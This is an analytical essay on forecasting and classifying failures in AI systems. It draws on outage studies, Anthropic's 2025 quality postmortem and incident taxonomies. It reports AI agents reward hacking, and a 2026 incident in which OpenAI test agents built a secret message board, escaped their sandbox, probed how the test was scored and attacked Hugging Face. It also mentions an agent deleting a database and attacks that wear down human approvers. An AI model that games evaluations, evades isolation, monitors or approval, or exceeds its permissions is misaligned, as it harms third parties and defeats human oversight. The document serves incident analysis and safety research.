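The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to doubt such lists in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems have two properties that make certain accidents unavoidable. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't intend and operators can't see. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, so operators have little time to notice a problem and few ways to work around it.

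His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, and the operators cut back the emergency supply. Engineers knew that valves stick and that people misread instruments, but nobody foresaw how these faults would combine.

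Perrow also argued that safety devices can make this worse, because each one adds interactions. If he is right, an engineer who lists single faults and multiplies their rates will miss the worst accidents, and adding redundancy to handle those faults may create new combinations of faults.

The AWS outage fits this description closely. It began when two copies of a program interfered with each other, and automatic health checks later made it worse. AWS had built both mechanisms to keep the service available. It seems very unlikely that anyone would have listed this sequence beforehand.

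However, a forecaster can predict the category of a failure without predicting the sequence of events. Timing bugs and overload after a restart were familiar problems, and a map of dependencies would have shown that EC2 needed DynamoDB to start new machines. An engineer could reasonably have predicted that a software fault in a shared database would eventually cause one of AWS's largest outages, without knowing which fault it would be or when it would occur.

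Perrow thought that accidents caused by unexpected interactions were much rarer than those caused by the failure of a single part. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt forecasts of which cause will produce the most outages, but more reason to doubt forecasts of which will do the most harm, because a few enormous failures can determine that ranking, as they did in Kuhn's telephone data.

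The theory is also hard to test. Perrow used his own judgement to place industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow gave no clear way to measure either. Without a measurement, almost any surprising accident can count as evidence that the system was complex and tightly coupled.

### Testable forecasts for AI systems

To be testable, a forecast about AI systems has to name the systems, the cause, the period and the measure, and give a probability. It also needs a rule for deciding which failures belong to the cause, and someone other than the forecaster to apply it. For example, the company in the opening example might publish this forecast:

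> If AI agents make at least 80% of our changes to live systems in 2027, we estimate a 70% probability that an agent's action will be the first component failure in more than half of our severe outages that year.

Making the forecast conditional on the share of changes agents make separates the growth in exposure from the risk per change. If agents make only 30% of the changes, the forecast is void. If they make 90% and cause few outages, either the forecaster overestimated the risk or the company reduced it. A record of failures per change and of new restrictions on agents would help show which. The company should also publish how many outages the reviewers couldn't classify, since a new cause may be among them.

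One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time averages 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. It takes many forecasts to detect such a small difference, so a company would do better to make separate predictions for each cause and each quarter than one prediction about the leading cause of the year.

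Salpekar and colleagues' estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs will stop every 18 minutes is more specific than most recent claims about AI infrastructure, and Meta can check it against its own logs. But the estimate doesn't cover which part will cause the most stops, and that has already changed once between Meta's large jobs.

Donnellan and colleagues say that AI could either reduce configuration errors or introduce new ones, which is compatible with any result. Their suggestion that the risk is moving from operators' mistakes to software faults is more useful because the next survey could contradict it. But only 74 respondents answered the relevant question, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points even if the sample is random. Uptime would need about 1,070 respondents who had suffered a major outage of IT systems or software to reduce that margin to 3 points.

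## What fails in deployed AI systems

A chatbot runs on the same kinds of servers, networks and databases as any other online service, so it can fail in the same ways. It can also stay online but give bad answers. Sometimes an ordinary fault has corrupted the answers, and sometimes every program is running correctly but the model has learned to do something its developers didn't want.

### Ten years of outages at Google

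A machine-learning *pipeline* is a chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and sends the updated model to the servers that use it. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined about a decade of outages in one of Google's oldest and largest pipelines. They asked whether each outage was specific to machine learning, and whether it arose because the pipeline ran on many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning.

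In slides, McGlohon (2021) reported that 30% of outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. An outage could be in both categories, so at least 30% were in neither. McGlohon's examples of the usual problems are badly validated changes, overload and unexpected interactions between systems, which also cause outages in ordinary cloud services.

The study shows that machine learning caused a minority of the outages, but not that it ranked low among the causes. A cause of 30% of outages can still be the largest if hardware, software, operators and networks share the other 70%.

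Faults in ordinary systems can also make a model's predictions worse. Underwood (2021) noted in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or a wrong server setting. He expected trustworthy ways of measuring quality to become ubiquitous. In another talk that year, *ML Outage Fable*, he said that quality was hard to monitor, so the public noticed many incidents first.

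### Incidents in Microsoft's language-model services

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models, mostly language models, for customers. When an incident had several causes, they classified it by the cause mentioned first in its summary. The *inference engine* in the table is the program that loads a trained model and runs it to answer requests.

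| Category | Incidents | Share | Commonest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates, bad servers |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Trouble while releasing changes |

Timeouts and exhausted resources account for about 65 of the 94 engine failures, or 42% of all incidents. In some cases the model produced an answer after the program that had passed on the request had stopped waiting. One remedy was to send long answers in pieces as the model wrote them. After Microsoft introduced measures of this kind, one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

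Like "network", "inference engine" identifies where a failure occurred rather than what caused it. A timeout can result from a bug, too few GPUs or an unusually long request. The share for operations is small partly because of how failures were categorized. Ranganathan and colleagues counted wrong deployment templates as infrastructure, and wrong headers (the labels that accompany a request) as model configuration. Moving both to operations would raise its share from 4% to about 22% and make it the second-largest category.

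Only about 5 incidents, or 3%, involved invalid output. The study probably missed most incidents in which the answers were readable but wrong, because every incident in it has an error code, which a server sends when a request fails. A server that returns a wrong answer normally reports success. In one case, garbled speech output did produce error codes, because other programs couldn't read it.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers an earlier period at Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024, and examines the systems' output more closely. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents. Most of these involved poor responses, and in the rest a content filter let harmful material through or blocked harmless material. The root causes were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers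 (14.1%) and operation errors (12.7%).

None of these five categories covers a model that behaves badly while everything around it works, so engineers may have classified some of these cases as incorrect use by customers. For example, when a prompt led to unexpected content, engineers sometimes advised the customer to reword it or switch to a more stable model, though the customer might reasonably have blamed the model.

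People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. But automatic monitors mostly check for slow or failed requests, and users were often the ones who noticed invalid output.

### When the service is up but the answers are worse

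*Degraded output* means that a service responds normally but its answers are worse than they should be. This counts as uptime in the availability formula. It is still a failure under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, but correct service is hard to define for a language model, since a request for an essay has many acceptable answers. Even a healthy model sometimes gives a bad answer, so a user who receives one can't tell whether anything has broken.

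In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The account below follows the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which accidentally misdirected many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers.

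About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of being affected. Some users had many more messages misrouted, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

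The second fault was a wrong setting that engineers introduced on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random, usually a likely one. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

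The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A workaround for another fault had hidden it for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the program for choosing tokens on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely one, because two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed the compiler bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results.

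This compiler bug was a Heisenbug. It appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran just before or after, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Gray's remedy for a Heisenbug is to retry, which would often have worked here. But no program retried, because none could detect that the answer was bad, as with silent data corruption.

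Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran standard sets of test questions and tried the change on a small group of servers. Such tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its score varies by about 13 between tests by chance. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the fault affects 8 questions. Even if the model gets all 8 wrong, its score drops by at most 8, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also said that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which further hides the damage.

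The same test should easily detect a fault that affects 16% of requests, but only if its questions take the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until they became more frequent later that month. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, but examples that users sent in helped them separate the faults. The engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first requests were misrouted. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the incident as resolved on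 17 September.

Underwood's remark that the public detects many quality problems first was still true four years later, and Anthropic did not yet have the trustworthy measurements he expected. His other observation also fits, since the causes were a routing mistake, a wrong setting and a compiler bug, all of which an engineer would recognise from other cloud services. Classifying this event by cause would have counted it as a software or configuration failure, and only a record of its symptoms would have shown that it was unlike a normal outage.

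### Faults that nobody programmed

A training program produces a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output scores well. Developers don't write the model's rules one by one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training program makes whatever led to a high score more likely in future. The model may therefore learn behavior that scores well but isn't what the developers wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a program that was supposed to win a boat-race game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing.

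OpenAI's technical report on the incident described below gives a more recent example. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the test set-up, used it to copy the original and handed in the copy. The grader gave the copy a high score, so the training reinforced this behaviour.

An investigator could call this a software fault, since the test set-up had a security weakness and the grader didn't check how the agent got its answer. But correcting both wouldn't change what the model had learned. The tendency would remain in the parameters like a dormant fault, and might have no effect until the model was given another task that was easier to cheat on than to complete. The model would then misbehave even though the program running it was working correctly.

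This makes learned behaviour harder to repair than an ordinary bug, because engineers can't find the faulty line and change it. They have to retrain the model with different tasks or scores, then test many situations to see whether the behaviour has become rarer. As with other software, running extra copies of the model gives little protection.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. In July 2026 it was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated machine with no internet access.

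According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service their machines shared, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

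OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents'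 scores.

#### The agents' conduct

The agents' conduct was itself a cause of the attack, because other agents in similar circumstances acted differently. Some read the message board, wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. Another wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. One agent stopped because of such doubts, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". A human security tester given an impossible exercise would probably have reported it to whoever set it.

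OpenAI searched its training records for the source of this behaviour. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data with other agents without permission, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI says only that this training may have contributed to the model's behaviour.

#### Containment

The isolated machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared a service that did, because agents needed it to install software. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service. An earlier message board, in May, required no flaws because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the service, which were enough to leave notes for others to find.

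OpenAI also had programs that monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate what the monitors could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

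#### The human set-up

People at OpenAI chose the tasks, time limits and safeguards. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible because the weakness couldn't be exploited, which the test's creators hadn't intended. The 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than its customers' agents can, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

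OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, agents attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often under the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products. That reduction might not have prevented the attack. If each agent had acted independently, a hundredfold reduction would still have left 12 of the 1,200 agents, and a single agent started the main message board.

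Staff also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after discovering that someone had taken control of the shared service, OpenAI shut it down and blocked the known weaknesses. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new board the next day.

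#### Assigning the cause

All three parts seem to have been necessary. Solvable tasks would have given the agents much less reason to look for a way out, better isolation would have kept them in, and agents that reported impossible tasks wouldn't have tried to leave. Responsibility can't sensibly be divided into percentages.

A rule that allows only one cause per failure would give an arbitrary result. The earliest events in OpenAI's account happened in May, when agents couldn't complete training tasks because they had no access to the necessary files. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component that failed, which here might be the people who prepared the tasks. Under Gray's rule, the cause would be whatever failed last, probably a security flaw at Hugging Face.

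The incident would barely appear in a list of outages. OpenAI reports that it did not affect the availability of its products. However, the agents used the shared service so heavily that the service became unavailable on 4 July, which many of the studies described above would have recorded as an overload.

The evidence is stronger for the agents' conduct than for the other two parts. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, but there was so much text that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. They focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI excluded the earlier training, its own investigation and its planned remedies from their scope, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. Almost everything known about how the model learned this behaviour and what staff knew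 beforehand therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

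### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate for agents requires a count of all the agents that ran. Wijk and colleagues give a rough count for this test, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. If there were 80,000, those shares fall to 1.5% and 0.9%.

Even these percentages are hard to interpret, because the agents influenced each other. Most of the 700 attackers found the attack through a single message board, so an analyst could count 700 failures or one. An analyst who counts one would need to divide by the number of similar tests that OpenAI and other companies have run, which they haven't published.

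Companies also decide what to reveal. Microsoft withheld the number of incidents from its study of generative AI services, and Anthropic said it doesn't usually publish so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the July attack on the 16th, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, as in an earlier break-in on 26 June, the public might not have heard about the attack.

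News coverage probably has the opposite bias and exaggerates the share of incidents due to learned behaviour. An agent that attacks another company makes a much better news story than a timeout, although timeouts are far more common in Microsoft's records.

### Is model behaviour a leading cause yet?

According to the published data, learned behaviour is not the main cause of serious incidents in language-model services. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of severe incidents in Microsoft's earlier study. Even if learned behaviour caused all of these, and engineers wrongly recorded them under infrastructure, configuration or code bugs, those three categories would still account for 58.7% of incidents, so the largest would account for at least 19.6%. Learned behaviour could come first only if it also caused many of the slowdowns and failed deployments, which is unlikely. But the data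 end in February 2024, when few companies let agents operate their systems.

The main cause of failure may be different if we count bad answers instead of incidents. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and fails to respond to 0.1% of them, while 1% of its answers contain a serious mistake that the model would make even on perfect hardware. That is about 1,000 failures from ordinary causes and 10,000 from the model. None of the mistakes would appear in an incident database, because they happen every day and nobody opens a ticket for them. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio depends on the model, the task and who decides what counts as a serious mistake. But the model would cause more failures than the ordinary causes even if its mistake rate were only slightly higher than the rate of failed requests.

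Learned behaviour might also rank higher if causes were ranked by harm, as Kuhn did with customer-minutes, because it contributed to a large event, the attack on Hugging Face. But that was one event with several causes, and nobody has published comparable measures of harm for a representative set of AI failures.

The evidence is thinnest for agents that change live systems. Replit's agent deleted a database, but no company has published both how many changes its agents made and how many failed. MAST, a dataset of failures by groups of cooperating agents, comes from test tasks rather than live services. Learned behaviour could already be the leading cause of failure for some company's agents, and the studies described here would not show it.

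## How to build a failure taxonomy for AI systems

A *failure taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for assigning failures to them. These categories and rules, chosen in advance, determine which changes a record of failures can reveal. For example, Microsoft's study of its generative AI services had no category for a model that has learned to behave badly. If such failures had doubled, the increase would have appeared under other headings, such as incorrect use by customers.

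### Two schemes from before modern AI

Avižienis and colleagues describe each fault with eight two-way choices. The coder decides whether the fault arose during development or operation, inside or outside the system, in hardware or software, and from natural causes or human action. The coder also decides whether it is permanent or transient, malicious or not, deliberate or not, and due to accident or incompetence. These choices allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, a fault caused by natural wear on a disc can't be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations.

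Because the choices are separate, this scheme can classify a faulty update as both a software fault and a human-made fault. European telecoms regulators have to decide whether such an update is a software problem or a human error.

Four more choices describe the failure itself: whether the content or the timing was wrong, whether the system signalled the problem, whether all users saw the same thing, and how serious the consequences were. Silent data corruption, for example, causes unsignalled content failures. An engineer who counted signalled and unsignalled failures separately could see that the unsignalled ones were becoming more common before anyone knew why.

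At IBM, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, wanted to know which stage of development had let a defect through. They didn't ask programmers directly, because the answers would be opinions. Instead, the programmer who corrects a defect chooses one of eight types that describe the correction:

- *function*: a capability is missing or wrong, and correcting it needs a formal design change
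- *interface*: two parts of the program don't fit together
- *checking*: the program fails to validate data before using it
- *assignment*: a few lines set a value wrongly
- *timing*: processes share a resource badly
- *build*: someone combined the wrong versions
- *documentation*: the manual or the maintenance notes are wrong
- *algorithm*: a procedure is wrong or too slow, but the design can stay

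Each defect type points to particular stages of development. A function defect points to the high-level design, even if testers find it just before release. In one pilot, the number of defects found in a program almost doubled in the final period, and nearly half of them were function defects. This suggested going back to review the design instead of testing more. But the researchers already knew that the program had a difficult history, so the pilot did not predict its problems. *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* cites a critic, Kan, who thought the link between defect types and project phases was still an open question.

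The IBM method works because a correction to a program usually shows what was wrong with it. A correction to a model's learned behaviour is less informative. Engineers who find a model cheating might retrain it on different tasks, and the retraining may work whether the original problem was the tasks, the scoring or the data. A version for AI could have a type for each of these causes, but engineers would often have to guess which one applied.

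### What the AI schemes classify

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers teams of AI agents that work on a task together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives MAST's 14 failure modes from logs of such teams. The modes include ignoring what another agent has said and failing to check the result.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a list written mainly for security staff. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many publications and sorts their causes by entity (human, AI system or other), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). Its staff also apply this scheme to incidents.

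Those incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Its *List of taxonomies* includes one for harm, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and one for technical causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* illustrates GMF with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The goal was translation, the method was a neural network, and the likely failure causes were limited training data and bias in that data.

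The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria that governments can use to report incidents in the same way.

The table compares the schemes. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between coders. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. A dash means there is nothing comparable to report.

| Scheme | Purpose | Unit | Source of the categories | Check on the coding |
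|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Explain why teams of agents fail | Log of one run | Observed test runs | κ = 0.88; 0.79 on new systems |
| Microsoft | Plan security tests and defences | Possible failure | Interviews and threat modelling, later test attacks | – |
| MIT causal scheme | Compare risks and incidents | Risk or incident | Published lists of risks | Confidence rating for incidents |
| CSET | Inform policy on harm | Incident | CSET's general framework | – |
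| GMF | Find technical causes | Incident | Tags that coders add as they work | Labels marked "known" or "potential" |
| OECD | Common reports across countries | Incident | Consultation with governments and others | – |

MAST's agreement score of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because three annotators reached it on 15 logs after revising the definitions together between rounds. The score of 0.79 better indicates how well the scheme works on systems that weren't used to develop it.

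For the incident schemes, the problem is different: public reports rarely contain technical details. When Pittaras and McGregor described GMF, experts had coded about 12% of the database, and about half of their labels were only "potential". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. A chart of incident causes over time would therefore partly reflect which incidents the coders had reached.

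### Observed or anticipated failures

Microsoft's security testers based the first version of their list on interviews, some early experience and *threat modelling* (working out how an attacker might proceed). They then spent a year attacking working agent systems. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that this confirmed some predictions and disproved others, and it adds seven categories.

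The testers succeeded most consistently by getting around human approval, for example by wearing down the person who had to approve each step. The first version already covered this, but it had almost nothing on agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attacker can mislead these agents with text too small for people to read. These test attacks show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to customers.

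MAST has the opposite weakness, because its categories come only from failures observed in teams with a shared goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. It needed categories for failures such as leaking secrets or misrepresenting facts, which rarely arise when all the agents are on the same side. The paper derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 recorded runs. No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

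*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues for using only documented failures of agents in real use, since threat models and staged tests describe what might happen. This would make each category's share of failures more meaningful. But a category would not exist until someone had recognised and recorded the first failure of its kind, which is late for anyone trying to anticipate changes. The paper also warns that public reports are especially uneven in how they cover interactions between agents and their users.

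It seems better to keep both kinds of category and mark each one as imagined, seen in tests or seen in service. An empty category takes little effort to maintain, and the first failure recorded in it is worth investigating.

### Is the model a part or an actor?

If engineers treat a model as a component of the system, they ask which stage of training or testing let the bad behaviour through, much as IBM's researchers did with code. If they treat it as an actor, they ask about its instructions, its permissions and what it was trying to do.

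In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues allowed for the second view. They defined administrators to include "other systems" with the authority to modify or repair a system, so Replit's agent would qualify. But their scheme has only natural faults and human-made faults, which result from human actions. An agent's decision to delete a database fits only if we count it as a delayed result of its developers' choices. The MIT scheme avoids this problem by allowing "AI" as the entity, but a coder who chooses "AI" may leave out the humans.

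Intent is harder to classify than either. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, even though the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents reporting that a document had not been provided when they had never contacted the agent that had it. Without detailed logs, an outsider can't tell whether such a report is a mistake or a lie.

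A coder can usually establish an agent's instructions, permissions and actions. The agent's motive should go in a separate, optional field, along with the evidence for it. Otherwise, a count of "deceptive" agents would depend heavily on how suspicious the coders were.

### Failure without a complete specification

Engineers often define a failure as a departure from the written specification. Avižienis and colleagues instead compare what the system does with what it is meant to do, because the specification may be wrong. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and failures of language models usually are.

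Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent against the instructions and interests of the person or organisation it represents. If a buyer sets a limit of $100 and the buyer's agent agrees to pay $120, the agent has failed the buyer, even though the sale goes through and the seller is happy. This method works well for limits like this one, but less well for a request such as "write a good essay".

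Incident databases instead select events based on harm, but their criteria differ. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, the AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports, counts an event as an incident only if the system led to harm, and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as *hazards*. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor. A chatbot could give worse answers for a month without being recorded in either.

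### Two incidents under three schemes

The table shows how a coder might classify Anthropic's bugs from August and September 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. These classifications are unofficial, and another coder could defend different ones.

| Scheme | Anthropic's bugs | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Several human-made, non-malicious software faults; wrong content, unsignalled, different for different users | Non-malicious development faults at OpenAI; a malicious outside fault at Hugging Face |
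| MIT causal scheme | Human, unintentional, after deployment | AI, intentional, before deployment |
| MAST | Outside its scope | Agents disobeyed the task's rules; some acted against their own reasoning |

The first scheme describes Anthropic's incident best. The compiler bug was a development fault and the wrong setting was an operational one. The misrouting could be either, depending on whether the code or its settings were wrong. The description of the failure also includes what made the bugs hard to find.

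The MIT scheme describes all three bugs with the same three words, which would also fit most ordinary outages. MAST doesn't apply because no team of agents was involved. An analyst who used only MAST would leave the incident unrecorded, and forcing it into one of the 14 MAST modes would produce a meaningless classification.

The schemes differ more on the Hugging Face incident. Under the first scheme, the classification depends on where the coder draws the system's boundary. From Hugging Face's side, intruders broke in to obtain information, which is malicious by Avižienis and colleagues' definition. From OpenAI's side, the agents were part of its system, and the faults were in the training, the impossible tasks and the flawed isolation. Nobody intended any of these faults to cause harm.

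Under the MIT scheme, the value for intent depends on whose intent counts, because the agents broke in deliberately but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. "Before deployment" is accurate for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but readers could think the harm stayed in a laboratory, when the victim was another company. The single value "AI" also leaves out the staff who turned off safeguards and allowed the tests to resume.

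MAST leaves out the staff too. It has modes for agents that ignore each other or withhold information, but these agents cooperated too well. MAST assumes that the team's goal was the right one and classifies the reasons the team didn't reach it.

Microsoft's list would not have filled the gap. One of its new categories covers an agent that gets another agent to act by claiming more authority than it has. The agent that posted "GO" did something similar, but Microsoft assumes that an attacker has compromised the first agent, and there was no attacker in this case.

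The schemes also count failures differently. The MIT scheme gives one entry for the attack, while MAST could give hundreds, one for each agent's log. Anthropic's three bugs could count as one incident or three. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or every time.

### Rules for a better scheme

#### Separate cause, behaviour and harm

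With separate fields for cause, behaviour and harm, the Hugging Face record would list the training, the impossible tasks and the weak isolation as causes. It would list the agents' unauthorised entry into another company's systems as the behaviour, and the theft of credentials, data and code as the harm. Anthropic's record would list wrong answers that set off no alarm as the behaviour, which would link the incident to others with quite different causes.

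Coders also find some of these fields harder than others. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and 84.7% for the harm, but only 67.3% for the failure mode, which describes how the agent went wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found acceptable agreement on harm but only moderate agreement on failure modes, so it treats any finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

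A single label that combined all three fields would be less accurate than any one of them. If the students' mistakes were independent across fields, they would get all three right only 48% of the time (0.847 × 0.847 × 0.673). With separate fields, an analyst can still rely on the harm field when the failure mode is in doubt.

Classifying each failure by cause, behaviour and harm takes more work and spreads the data more thinly. Six causes, six behaviours and ten kinds of harm make 360 combinations, so even 1,331 incidents would average fewer than four in each. An analyst could study one field at a time, or perhaps two, but not all three together.

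#### Allow several causes

Some researchers assign each failure a single cause. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), experts named the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. *AgentRx* (2026) also gives the critical step one label, and settles doubtful cases with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For instance, an agent that understood the request but made a bad plan gets a different label from one that made a good plan and didn't follow it.

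This is a sensible way to debug a single run, because the programmer needs somewhere to start. It works badly for the Hugging Face attack, where three conditions all seem to have been necessary and two of them weren't steps by an agent. Regulators also seem to want more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft EU code of practice that would require AI companies to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident and the factors that contributed to the system's output.

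When a failure can have several causes, the shares of failures no longer add up to 100%, and shares of causes can look like shares of outages, as Gunawi and colleagues' did. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) compromises by giving each failed run one primary MAST label and any number of secondary ones, and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. This allows a ranking by primary label while keeping a record of what else went wrong.

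The list of causes also needs a limit, because every cause has causes of its own. One workable rule is to include a cause only if changing it alone would probably have prevented the failure or made it much less serious. Coders must judge this in hindsight, and they will sometimes disagree. Recording what engineers changed afterwards is less open to opinion, as IBM's researchers recognised, but a company may choose the cheapest remedy instead of the most relevant one.

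#### Watch "other" and "unknown"

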